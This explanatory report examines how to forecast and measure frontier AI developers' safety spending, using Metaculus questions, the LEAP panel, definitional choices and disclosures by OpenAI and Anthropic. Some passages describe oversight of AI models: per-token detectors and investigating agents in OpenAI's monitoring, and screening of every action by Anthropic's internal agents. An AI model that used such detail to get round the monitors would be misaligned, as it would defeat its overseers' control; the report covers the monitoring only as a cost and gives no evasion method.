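# Aggregating expert forecasts of what frontier AI developers spend on safety

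## What is being forecast, and who has tried

A forecast of AI safety spending is an estimate of how much frontier developers will put into making their systems less likely to cause serious harm. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety spending is the money, computing capacity (compute) or staff time they use on safety. Compute counts because researchers can run very few experiments without it.

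Most discussion concerns the safety share, which is safety spending divided by some stated total. The share depends heavily on the total chosen. For example, a developer that spends $200 million on safety, $2 billion on all research and development (R&D) and $10 billion in total has a safety share of 10 percent of R&D costs or 2 percent of all costs.

Outsiders seldom know even the current figure, so any one person's estimate of a future one is partly guesswork. Forecasters usually ask several people and combine their answers into an aggregate forecast, which is a single number or probability distribution. If three experts expect safety shares of 2, 4 and 9 percent, the mean is 5 percent and the median is 4 percent. Combining helps to the extent that the experts err in different directions. A forecasting panel is a group that an organiser recruits to make these forecasts, often asking the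 same people questions month after month. When the forecast date arrives, the organiser decides the outcome using rules written beforehand, which is called resolution.

A philanthropic funder would want a forecast of developers' safety spending because grants do more good where the companies won't pay for the work themselves. A regulator considering a minimum safety share needs a baseline, because a floor of 5 percent changes nothing if every developer would have spent 8 percent anyway. Researchers who model AI risk need the forecast as an input. The funder needs dollars by topic, the regulator needs a separate figure for each company, and the modeller perhaps needs compute across the whole industry.

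### Four statements that share a percentage

"Ten percent for safety" can be a forecast (what a developer will spend), a recommendation (what it should spend), a pledge (what it promises to spend) or a report (what it did spend). People easily confuse these, and averaging them together gives a misleading result.

A forecast has a date and some expression of uncertainty, and the outcome is evidence for or against it. "There is a 70 percent chance that developer A puts at least 10 percent of its R&D compute into safety in 2027" is a forecast. The person who makes it may think 10 percent is far too little or too much.

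*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, called for at least a third of AI R&D budgets to go to safety. This is a recommendation rather than a forecast, so even a 3 percent share in 2027 would not prove it wrong. It does provide weak evidence that the actual share is below a third, because people rarely campaign for what already happens. Adding 33 percent to the three expert estimates above, as if it were a fourth forecast, would raise their mean from 5 to 12 percent, even though the recommendation, if anything, implies a low share.

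A pledge is closer to a forecast, since the company that makes it also controls the spending, but a forecaster still has to allow for the chance that the company breaks it. Suppose a developer promises 20 percent (the figure in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which covered the compute it had secured by then), and a forecaster gives the promise a 40 percent chance of being kept and expects a share of 5 percent otherwise. The forecaster's expected share is then 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 percent. The 40 and 5 percent figures are invented, but turning a pledge into a forecast requires some calculation of this kind.

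A report describes past spending, and it is the only one of the four that can resolve a forecast. It can still be wrong, or be correct under a different definition of safety from the one the forecasters had in mind.

### The one public question

Only one known public forecasting question is directly about developers' safety spending. It is on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter probabilities for dated questions: *Will all frontier labs dedicate at least 10% of compute to alignment/safety* in 2029? ("Frontier labs" are frontier developers, and "alignment" is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.) The question had 8 forecasters in December 2024.

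Metaculus showed two percentages with it, 60% labelled "Your forecast of Crowd Median" and 46% labelled "Your forecast". Both labels describe an individual user's entries, the first a guess at what the others think and the second the user's own opinion. Neither is the median of the eight visitors' forecasts, so it would be a mistake to quote either as the crowd's view. Even the actual median would be weak evidence, because it would come from only eight self-selected people.

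The question had no resolution rules there, and its title leaves several things undefined. Rules would need to specify which companies count as frontier labs. One workable rule would count any company whose largest recent training run came within a factor of 100 of the record; a stricter rule would leave two or three companies. Rules would also need to define what "compute" covers. If a developer uses half its chips to serve customers, and none of that counts as safety work, then reaching 10 percent of all compute takes 20 percent of the rest. Finally, they would need to specify who would measure this in 2029 and what happens to the question if a developer declines to publish.

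The word "all" causes a separate problem, which would remain even if the rules were perfect. Suppose there are five frontier labs and each has a 60 percent chance of reaching the threshold. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reach it is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. If a law or a frightening accident pushes them the same way, so that they all reach it or all miss it, the chance is 60 percent. The table also includes an intermediate case, with a 50 percent chance that a shared cause determines what every lab does and a 50 percent chance that each lab decides independently.

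| Number of labs, each with a 60% chance | All independent | Even odds of a shared cause | All move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| 5 | 8% | 34% | 60% |
| 8 | 2% | 31% | 60% |

The true range is wider still, because the joint chance can be as low as zero. If five labs each have a 60 percent chance, two fail on average, so it is possible for at least one to fail every time. That could happen if labs treat one another's safety work as a substitute for their own. For *n* labs, the joint chance can't exceed the lowest individual chance, and it can't fall below the sum of the individual chances minus (*n* − 1), or zero if that is negative. For example, if one of the five labs has a 10 percent chance, the joint chance is at most 10 percent, whatever the other four labs' chances are.

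It is also hard to infer each lab's chance of success from a joint forecast. Suppose a crowd put the chance that all five labs succeed at 20 percent, and each lab was equally likely to succeed. Each lab's own chance would be 20 percent if the labs always succeeded or failed together, about 72 percent if their outcomes were independent, and as much as 84 percent if no two labs ever failed together. A regulator could therefore learn very little from the joint forecast about what a typical developer will do.

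The answer also provides little information about amounts. With five labs of equal size, the question resolves No if four devote 30 percent of their compute to safety and the fifth devotes 9 percent, an industry average of almost 26 percent. It resolves Yes if all five devote exactly 10 percent, even though that amounts to well under half as much safety work.

Related questions suggest that forecasters give lower odds when every lab must meet a condition. By June 2026, 51 forecasters had answered the Metaculus question *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier lab on alignment or safety research on January 1, 2030*, and they put the chance at 11 percent. Collaboration can be as little as a joint paper or a shared test, which takes far fewer resources than a tenth of a frontier developer's compute. Neither event implies the other, so the 11 percent doesn't cap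 the probability for the spending question, but it gives little support for a high one.

Another Metaculus entry, with 41 forecasters and the short title "Leading Lab No Safety", is more directly relevant. It had already resolved Yes for 2026 and stood at 28 percent for 2030. The title appears to mean that at least one leading lab has no safety team. If so, forecasters saw a 72 percent chance that every leading lab would have one in 2030. A company with no safety team is unlikely to spend a tenth of its compute on safety, so 72 percent is also a rough ceiling for the spending question, allowing for a one-year gap and any differences between the two definitions of a lab.

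### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The obvious place to look for something better than eight visitors to a website is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine forecasts, launched it in June 2025 and planned to survey the same people every month for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They recruited 339 experts, aiming for those whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, contributed to the cost.

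The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, many of them at think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. According to Murphy and colleagues, most of LEAP's superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2 percent in at least one year of a forecasting competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest through strong results on a public forecasting site.

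Of the 76 industry experts on LEAP's panel, 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. They make up 6 percent of the full expert panel. Some of them might know roughly what their employer spends on safety, but almost everyone else would be estimating a figure they have never seen. On the subjects LEAP covered first, whether experts worked in the industry made little difference to their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the expert groups pair by pair and found statistically significant gaps in 32 of 408 comparisons, about what chance alone would produce. But those subjects included electricity use and drug sales, where an economist can look up much the same data as an engineer at OpenAI. There is no strong reason to expect the same agreement about a figure in a company's internal accounts.

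For most quantities in the questionnaires, each panelist gives a median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and often also a 25th and a 75th percentile. The headline figure is usually the median of the experts' medians. For example, Murphy and colleagues report a median of 18 percent and a 25th percentile of 9 percent for the share of US work hours that people will do with the help of generative AI in 2030. This means the typical expert gave a 75 percent chance that the share would be at least 9 percent. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

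This format would suit safety spending far better than a yes-or-no question about all labs. A panelist could give three percentiles for a named developer's safety share in a given year without assuming anything about how the labs influence one another. Judging by the rest of LEAP, the answers would still vary widely. Across the questions that let panelists express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49 percent of the total variation to experts' uncertainty about their own answers and 51 percent to disagreement between experts.

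Wording can go wrong even with this much preparation. In its first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked panelists to predict which one the average LEAP panelist would say, in 2030, matched the world best. The question asked for a forecast of other people's future opinions, not of AI progress. A pseudonymous critic, titotal, argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many respondents had probably misread the long, complicated question and given their own odds for each scenario. The institute changed the wording of its report, as readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* noted, but maintained that its main findings stood. The problem is relevant to safety spending because the true figure stays secret, and asking what experts will later believe is one of the few ways to resolve a forecast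 of a secret outcome.

LEAP's published summaries contain no sign that it has asked about safety spending. The first three waves covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social effects. Their closest forecast was of total private investment in AI, with no safety component. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from Wave 4, held in November and December 2025, of coding performance, junior hiring, company valuations and data centre capacity. The wave's theme was AI R&D, and much safety spending comes from R&D budgets, but the summary does not cover how developers divide those budgets.

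The next three waves appear to have covered security and geopolitics, robotics, and the economic effects of AI, judging by the list of recent topics in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which presents Wave 8. Wave 5 also included a question on when AI systems would outperform superforecasters, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), a commentary by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions.

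Wave 9, in May and June 2026, came closest to this topic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's odds on catastrophes, cybercrime losses and government intervention. The median expert saw a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The report's highlights do not include a forecast of what developers will spend on safety. Wave 10 turned to benefits, as the title of the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* indicates.

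The surveys probably did not ask about safety spending, but these summaries omit some questions, so a minor item on safety budgets could be in one of the full questionnaires, most plausibly in Waves 5 to 7. Such a question would fit most naturally under "AI safety and alignment", which the Forecasting Research Institute listed at launch as the last of nine planned themes. None of the themes it has given for Waves 4 to 10 matches that one.

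## What counts as safety spending

A panel that did ask about safety spending would have to tell its members what to count. Two experts who agree about everything a developer does can still give estimates that differ severalfold if one counts only alignment research and the other also counts the security department.

### Narrow, middle and broad definitions

Seven activities could reasonably count as safety work, starting with alignment research. Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings to explain its outputs. Dangerous-capability testing checks whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks on its own. Misuse safeguards are the filters and training that stop users from getting such help. Monitoring tracks what models do in use and flags or blocks harmful actions. Information security protects the models from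 theft. Policy staff write the company's safety rules and deal with governments.

A narrow definition includes only alignment and interpretability research. A middle definition adds testing, misuse safeguards and monitoring, so it covers all work on the models themselves to prevent serious harm. A broad definition adds information security and policy staff. Anthropic's safety roadmap is closest to the broad definition, since its projects have included a look at isolated computer networks (a security measure) and a roadmap for policymakers.

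The table applies these definitions to an invented developer with 4,000 staff and costs of $10 billion a year.

| Activity | Cost ($ million) | Staff | Narrowest definition that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 110 | 130 | Narrow |
| Interpretability | 40 | 70 | Narrow |
| Dangerous-capability testing | 50 | 60 | Middle |
| Misuse safeguards | 80 | 100 | Middle |
| Monitoring | 120 | 40 | Middle |
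| Information security | 250 | 300 | Broad |
| Policy staff | 50 | 100 | Broad |

This developer spends 1.5 percent of its costs on safety under the narrow definition, 4 percent under the middle one and 7 percent under the broad one. As a share of staff, the figures under the same definitions are 5, 10 and 20 percent. All six numbers are correct, and the largest is about 13 times the smallest.

The middle definition is the best default. The broad definition includes information security and policy staff, but a company with valuable trade secrets would buy most of its information security even if its models were harmless, and policy staff may spend part of their time lobbying against safety rules. The narrow definition suits a philanthropic funder of alignment research, but it leaves out the testing and safeguards that a regulator would care about most.

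Some spending may not count as safety spending even under the broad definition. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) mentions a $200 million commitment by Anthropic to work with governments on studying how AI changes economies and societies. Such research could help people cope with job losses, but it doesn't make a model less likely to cause serious harm, unless job losses count as serious harm. Including a sum that large would more than double the invented developer's narrow budget.

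### Hard cases

Much of the training that makes a model safer also makes it a better product. A model that follows instructions reliably is less likely to wipe a customer's files, and the customer will pay more for it. Suppose 4 percent of a developer's R&D compute goes to work done only for safety, and another 10 percent goes to training that serves both purposes. The safety share is 4 percent if none of the dual-purpose training counts, 14 percent if all of it does, and 9 percent if half does. In principle, one could count only what the developer would not have spent without the safety benefit, but even its own managers might struggle to estimate that amount.

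Anthropic used a simpler rule for its estimate that 6 percent of its R&D compute went to safety in a week of July 2026. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic classed compute as capability work, meaning work that makes models more powerful, if it advanced safety and capability equally. The rule probably understates safety work, but it makes it harder for a company to raise its figure by relabelling ordinary training as safety work.

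How to classify mixed work matters for regulation as well as accounting. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who must fix a developer's compute shares before knowing how safety research works. In the main version of the model, this ignorance can raise the chance of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points compared with an informed choice. Learning whether safety work also advances capability would remove all of this added risk, while learning whether safety research is unusually unproductive would remove none of it. The risk figures come from one assumed scenario, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. If safety work also speeds up capability research, a given safety share causes less delay and customers lose less, so the regulator could have set a larger share.

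Outsiders are badly placed to classify a developer's spending. Cloud companies can see whether a customer's chips are training a model or running a finished one (inference), but as Gan notes, it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, so in practice developers will label their own spending.

Monitoring that runs on every query is an operating cost rather than a research cost. If customers use a model four times as much, the monitoring bill roughly quadruples, even if the company's approach to safety hasn't changed. Monitoring still belongs in the middle definition because it prevents harm. Its share of total compute is smaller than its overhead, though the two are often confused. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the covered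 work used 10 of every 100 units of compute, monitoring would add 2 units and take about 2 percent of the new total. If it covered everything, its share would be 20/120, or about 17 percent.

The word "deployed" also needs care, because developers are among the heaviest users of their own models. About 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Soni reports that a monitoring system screens every action before an agent takes it. A definition limited to products that customers use would exclude this monitoring. It would also exclude the work of human reviewers, who receive about 50 high-priority cases a week, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

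Agents also do safety research, so headcount is a poor guide to how much of it a company does. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours on a safety problem, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. If a researcher costs $750,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the humans' week cost about $29,000. On that assumption, the agents' project was cheaper and got further, but it would barely affect a count of safety staff. Anthropic ran the comparison itself on a single problem, and the ratio may be quite different elsewhere. A sensible rule is to count the compute by the project's purpose, whoever does the work, and to leave agents out of staff totals, where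 30,000 of them would far outnumber the humans.

Delay can be the most expensive safety precaution. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public disclosed that the company had put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a one-month delay that cost it 5 percent of that month's revenue would forgo about $136 million. This loss would not appear in the accounts, and estimating it means guessing what customers would have bought. A company could also describe any late product as a safety delay. It is therefore better to leave lost revenue out and report delays separately. Compute that a pause frees up does count if the developer then uses it for safety. Constantin reports that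 OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards while its largest planned training run was on hold in August 2026. The middle definition covers those tests.

Grants to outside researchers should count once, in the year the developer pays them, under whichever heading fits the research. Gifts in kind are harder to value. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has received access and tokens (the units of text that models process and developers charge for) from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. On that estimate, free tokens with a list price of $1 million would cost Anthropic about $150,000 to supply. Anyone who excludes revenue lost to delays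 should use the $150,000, since the other $850,000 is also revenue the company never received.

### Choosing the total

Safety spending is commonly measured as a share of all costs, R&D costs, all compute, R&D compute or staff. Each of these denominators needs a precise definition. For example, "all costs" could include or exclude accounting charges. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on financial instruments that can convert into shares. Its operating loss was $693 million, according to The Indian Express, which implies operating costs of about $17 billion. A safety budget of $300 million would be 1.8 percent of those operating costs, or about 0.3 percent of a total that included the accounting charge. Operating costs are the sensible choice because the charge did not pay for any of the company's activities.

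R&D costs exclude sales, marketing and the cost of serving customers, but they may include more than research. According to Tom's Hardware, the R&D line in Anthropic's accounts consists mostly of compute for training and research, plus the company's internal use of its models.

A developer's safety share of "all compute" depends on whose chips count. Frontier developers rent much of their capacity, and Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI does not control. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including those chips may raise OpenAI's total by around 25 percent, which would reduce a 5 percent safety share to 4 percent. The choice matters even more for a developer inside a larger company. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute, so its safety share would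 be more than twice as large if measured against its own compute instead of Google's.

Shares of money, compute and staff differ within one company because activities use them in different proportions. A large training run can occupy a great many chips and need few people, whereas a policy team needs people and almost no chips. Anthropic itself cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on human expertise, as Business Today reports. The share of money is a weighted average of the others:

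safety share of costs = (compute's part of costs × safety share of compute) + (pay's part of costs × safety share of pay) + (everything else's part of costs × safety share of everything else)

Compute made up about 53 percent of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026. Suppose, using invented figures, that pay made up another 20 percent and everything else 27 percent, and that safety took 3 percent of the compute, 15 percent of the pay and 2 percent of the rest. The safety share of costs would be 0.53 × 3 + 0.20 × 15 + 0.27 × 2, or about 5 percent. A critic could still truthfully quote the 3 percent share of compute, and the company's press office the 15 percent share of pay.

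### Choosing the period

Safety's share of R&D compute can be misleading when measured over a single week. If safety projects use 6 units of compute every week, their share is 6 percent in a week when all R&D uses 100 units and 3 percent when a big training run pushes the total to 200. Measuring over a full year evens this out, but the share can still fall quickly when total spending grows fast. Gan reports that Anthropic's quarterly compute and infrastructure expense quadrupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, which means it doubled about every six months. At that pace, if a safety budget were fixed in dollars, its share of compute spending would halve every six months.

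Growth in compute also affects how to average the safety share over a year. With compute doubling every six months, two-thirds of the year's compute falls in the second half. If the safety share is 8 percent in the first half and 5 percent in the second, the share for the year is 6 percent, although the simple average is 6.5 percent. A forecasting question should therefore ask for the year's total safety compute divided by the year's total compute.

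Pledges that run for several years are the hardest to translate. OpenAI's 2023 pledge ran for four years but covered only 20 percent of the compute it had already secured. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to around 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Twenty percent of the 2023 figure is 20,000 chips, or 1.2 percent of the 2025 figure. "Secured" may have included chips on order, so the percentage could be higher, but it would still be far below 20.

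### Converting between R&D compute and all compute

If all the safety work happens within R&D, the conversion is a multiplication:

safety share of all compute = safety share of R&D compute × R&D's share of all compute

A 6 percent share of R&D compute equals 3 percent of all compute when R&D uses half of the total, and about 4.4 percent when R&D uses 73 percent. For a lab at 73 percent, the Metaculus question's threshold of 10 percent of all compute equals 13.7 percent of R&D compute.

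Monitoring customers' queries uses compute outside R&D, so it has to be added to the simple formula as a separate term. If R&D takes half of all compute, safety takes 6 percent of that half, and monitors take 5 percent of the other half, then safety's share of all compute is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 percent.

R&D's share of compute spending is uncertain and has changed a great deal. Gan cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI put about three-quarters of its compute spending into R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025, and Anthropic about 60 percent in 2025. For 2026, Gan infers from Anthropic's prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year, so at least 73 percent went elsewhere.

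That 73 percent covers everything except serving paying customers, so it includes more than R&D. It also includes free use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and use by Anthropic's own staff for any purpose, which could include drafting contracts or answering support emails. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million of the $8.95 billion compute bill. Subtracting that leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use together. Nobody has published a figure for internal use alone, so R&D's share could be below 66 percent. The 2025 figures are consistent with this. According to the prospectus, at least 62 percent went to uses other than serving paying customers, slightly more than the 60 percent that Epoch AI attributed to R&D.

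The last column of this table shows what a 6 percent safety share would become if each figure were the right one for R&D.

| Developer and period | Share of compute spending | What it covers | Safety's share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | R&D | 4.5% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | R&D | 3.0% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | R&D | 3.6% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | R&D and internal use | 4.0% |
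| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | R&D, internal use and free users | 4.4% |

The OpenAI rows are hypothetical, because the 6 percent is Anthropic's figure. Even the Anthropic rows combine a share of compute in one July week with shares of spending over a half-year or more. Six percent of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware assigns to training, research and internal use is about $360 million over six months. This rough estimate covers only compute, not salaries.

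### A question experts could answer

Journalists disagreed about what Anthropic's estimate measured. Anthropic gave a figure of 12 percent as well as the 6 percent. Soni describes the 12 percent as safety's share of the compute for research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of R&D compute that goes to AI-driven research, which would make it unrelated to safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the whole range of 6 to 12 percent "safety monitoring", which is only one of the seven activities. Soni's version is probably right, since Business Today gives the same one. Forecasters working from a one-line question will differ even more than these reporters, who had the announcement in front of them.

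A usable question has to fix the company, numerator, denominator, period and source of resolution. For example:

> What percentage of the compute that Anthropic uses for AI R&D in 2027, measured in chip-hours weighted by chip performance, will go to projects whose main purpose is alignment, interpretability, dangerous-capability testing, misuse safeguards or monitoring? The question resolves to the first full-year figure, under substantially this definition, that Anthropic or an outside evaluator with access to its records publishes by 30 June 2028. If neither publishes one by then, the question is void.

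Panelists would answer in percentiles, as in LEAP.

| Wording | Ambiguity it removes |
|---|---|
| "Anthropic uses" | Rented chips count. Chips on which a cloud partner runs Claude for its own customers don't. |
| "for AI R&D" | Paying customers, free users and office use of Claude are outside the total, and so is the monitoring of customers' queries. |
| "from 1 January to 31 December 2027" | A sample week or a multi-year pledge can't resolve the question. |
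| "chip-hours weighted by chip performance" | A change in rental prices can't alter the answer. |
| "projects whose main purpose is" | Training that serves safety and capability equally doesn't count. An AI agent's compute counts according to its project. |
| The list of five activities | This is the middle definition, so security and policy work are out. Monitoring of in-house research agents is in. |
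| "first full-year figure, under substantially this definition" | Later revisions don't matter, and a figure for some wider category can't stand in for the one in the question. |
| "void" | Silence doesn't count as zero. |

A forecasting question about safety spending is more likely to be resolved if it asks about compute rather than money. Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Compute allocation, however, is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also sets out a plan to give outside evaluators access to internal data so that they can monitor metrics of this kind.

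An outside evaluator can confirm a number but may not be free to publish the evidence for it. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted. Under similar terms, an evaluator might publish a safety share of 7 percent but not the list of projects behind it. The forecasting question would resolve, but readers could not check how Anthropic had classified its mixed-purpose training.

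## What developers disclose and what they may withhold

Nearly all public figures on safety spending come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company decided what to measure and when to announce it, and no outsider is known to have confirmed any of the figures.

### OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would give 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team called Superalignment. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led it.

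The promise could mean very different amounts of compute. If it covered about 20,000 chips, as Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2023 implies, the team could have expected to use all of them for four years. But the promise could also have meant one year's use of 20,000 chips, spread over four years. That is 5,000 chips at a time, or only 0.3 percent of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025.

Unnamed sources told Fortune (2024) in May 2024 that OpenAI never met the pledge. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team its requests for compute had failed, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither responded to Fortune. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

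After resigning that month, Leike made the same complaint publicly, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He had led the team, so his account makes the unnamed sources more believable. But neither he nor the sources published a number, so it isn't clear whether the team received half the compute it expected or almost none.

The pledge's four years run until July 2027, so a forecaster who took the wording literally could not yet resolve a question on it. However, OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, so any later claim to have kept the pledge would have to count safety work done elsewhere in the company.

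Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved towards that wider definition that summer when he described the commitment on X as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. In the same post, he announced that a US government institute would get early access to OpenAI's next model, as Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported. Altman's wording lets OpenAI count far more work as safety, but it also drops the words "to date". If the 20 percent applied to all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, it would come to 340,000 instead of 20,000.

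Staff numbers also appear to have declined over the same period. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) in August 2024 that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most work) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He had left the company by then and was counting from memory and contacts. His count covers only one kind of safety work and would exclude, for example, engineers who build filters against misuse.

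OpenAI will not bill customers for the 20 percent compute overhead of its new monitoring system, a figure that appeared in August 2026, according to Constantin. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that detectors that use little compute scan a model's internal activity as it produces each token, and increasingly capable AI agents investigate suspicious cases. For models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires the system during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and during tests in which the model can use tools. The system also covers every use of Astra, a more powerful model.

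The overhead varies with the workload and is easy to misread. Xataka wrote in its headline that AI companies devote 20 percent of their resources to alignment, but explained in the article that OpenAI made no such claim about its chips, budget or researchers. A reader who remembered the 2023 pledge could easily conclude from the headline that OpenAI had kept it.

OpenAI has published some figures that let outsiders estimate how much work the monitoring covers. On 7 August 2026, it moved Astra into more secure computing environments because of evidence that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent and those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The increase offset about 85 percent of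 the decrease.

These three percentages are enough to calculate the shares. If Astra-class models started with 100 units, they lost 59.2, and other models gained 85 percent of that, or about 50. Since 50 units was a 17.2 percent rise, the other models must have started with about 293. Astra-class models therefore fell from about 25 percent of the total to about 11 percent. If the new monitoring covered only the Astra-class work at that point, it would have added about 2 percent to the compute in OpenAI's analysis. The actual figure was probably higher because the monitoring also covers some work on other models.

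The chips the restriction freed went mostly to other models, and the figures don't show how much of that computing was safety work. A drop in the compute used on a dangerous model is therefore poor evidence that safety spending rose.

In September 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, reportedly told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10 percent of compute had moved from training new models to safety work. This figure describes a change, so it doesn't show how much compute safety work received before or after. If safety work had been using 3 percent of the same total, it would now use 8 to 13 percent. It is also unclear which total Chen meant. If he meant 5 to 10 percent of the compute for training new models, and such training used 40 percent of all compute, the shift was only 2 to 4 percent of all compute. His words would also fit a temporary transfer during the summer's pause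 in training, which would make little difference to a full-year figure.

### Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that safety took 6 percent of its R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. This is the most useful public figure because it has a numerator, a denominator and a date. Anthropic published it as a snapshot on 17 September 2026 and said it expected such numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down. The company produced the July figure itself, although outside evaluators are due to monitor the metric.

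In *AI is now building AI*, Raj also reads the accompanying 12 percent as safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research. If so, AI-driven research used at most half of all R&D compute, because 12 percent of half already equals the overall safety share of 6 percent. If it used a quarter, safety took 4 percent of the rest, since 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6. If AI-driven research then grew to half of R&D compute and neither rate changed, the overall safety share would rise to 8 percent without anyone deciding to spend more on safety. Forecasters who expect AI to take over more of the research should account for this, although the two rates could easily change as well.

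Anthropic's chief executive has described its commitment more generously, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks, informing the public about them and advocating regulation (Amodei, 2026). That category is much broader than safety research, and "efforts" could mean money, staff time or management attention. The phrase is compatible with a 6 percent compute share, but also with 2 percent or 25 percent.

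On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 technical employees, some of them senior team leaders, to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of others, mainly from the teams that train models and run them for users, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If the two groups total about 150 people and each person costs $750,000 a year, the moves represent roughly $110 million of staff time a year.

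That money adds to safety spending but not to Anthropic's payroll, since the company already employed these people. The announcement gave no total, so the share is also hard to calculate. One hundred and fifty people would be 10 percent of a technical staff of 1,500, or 5 percent of a staff of 3,000. The list of projects also includes security, which counts only under the broad definition of safety spending. If 60 of the 150 people were assigned to security, the middle definition would count the other 90.

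Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks at the same time, and it built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The clusters probably cost a lot, but they are mainly meant to prevent model theft, so they too count only under the broad definition. Mathur reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Converting this measure of work into money would require a cost per repair. AI now finds many such flaws, and fixing one could cost a few dollars or many thousands.

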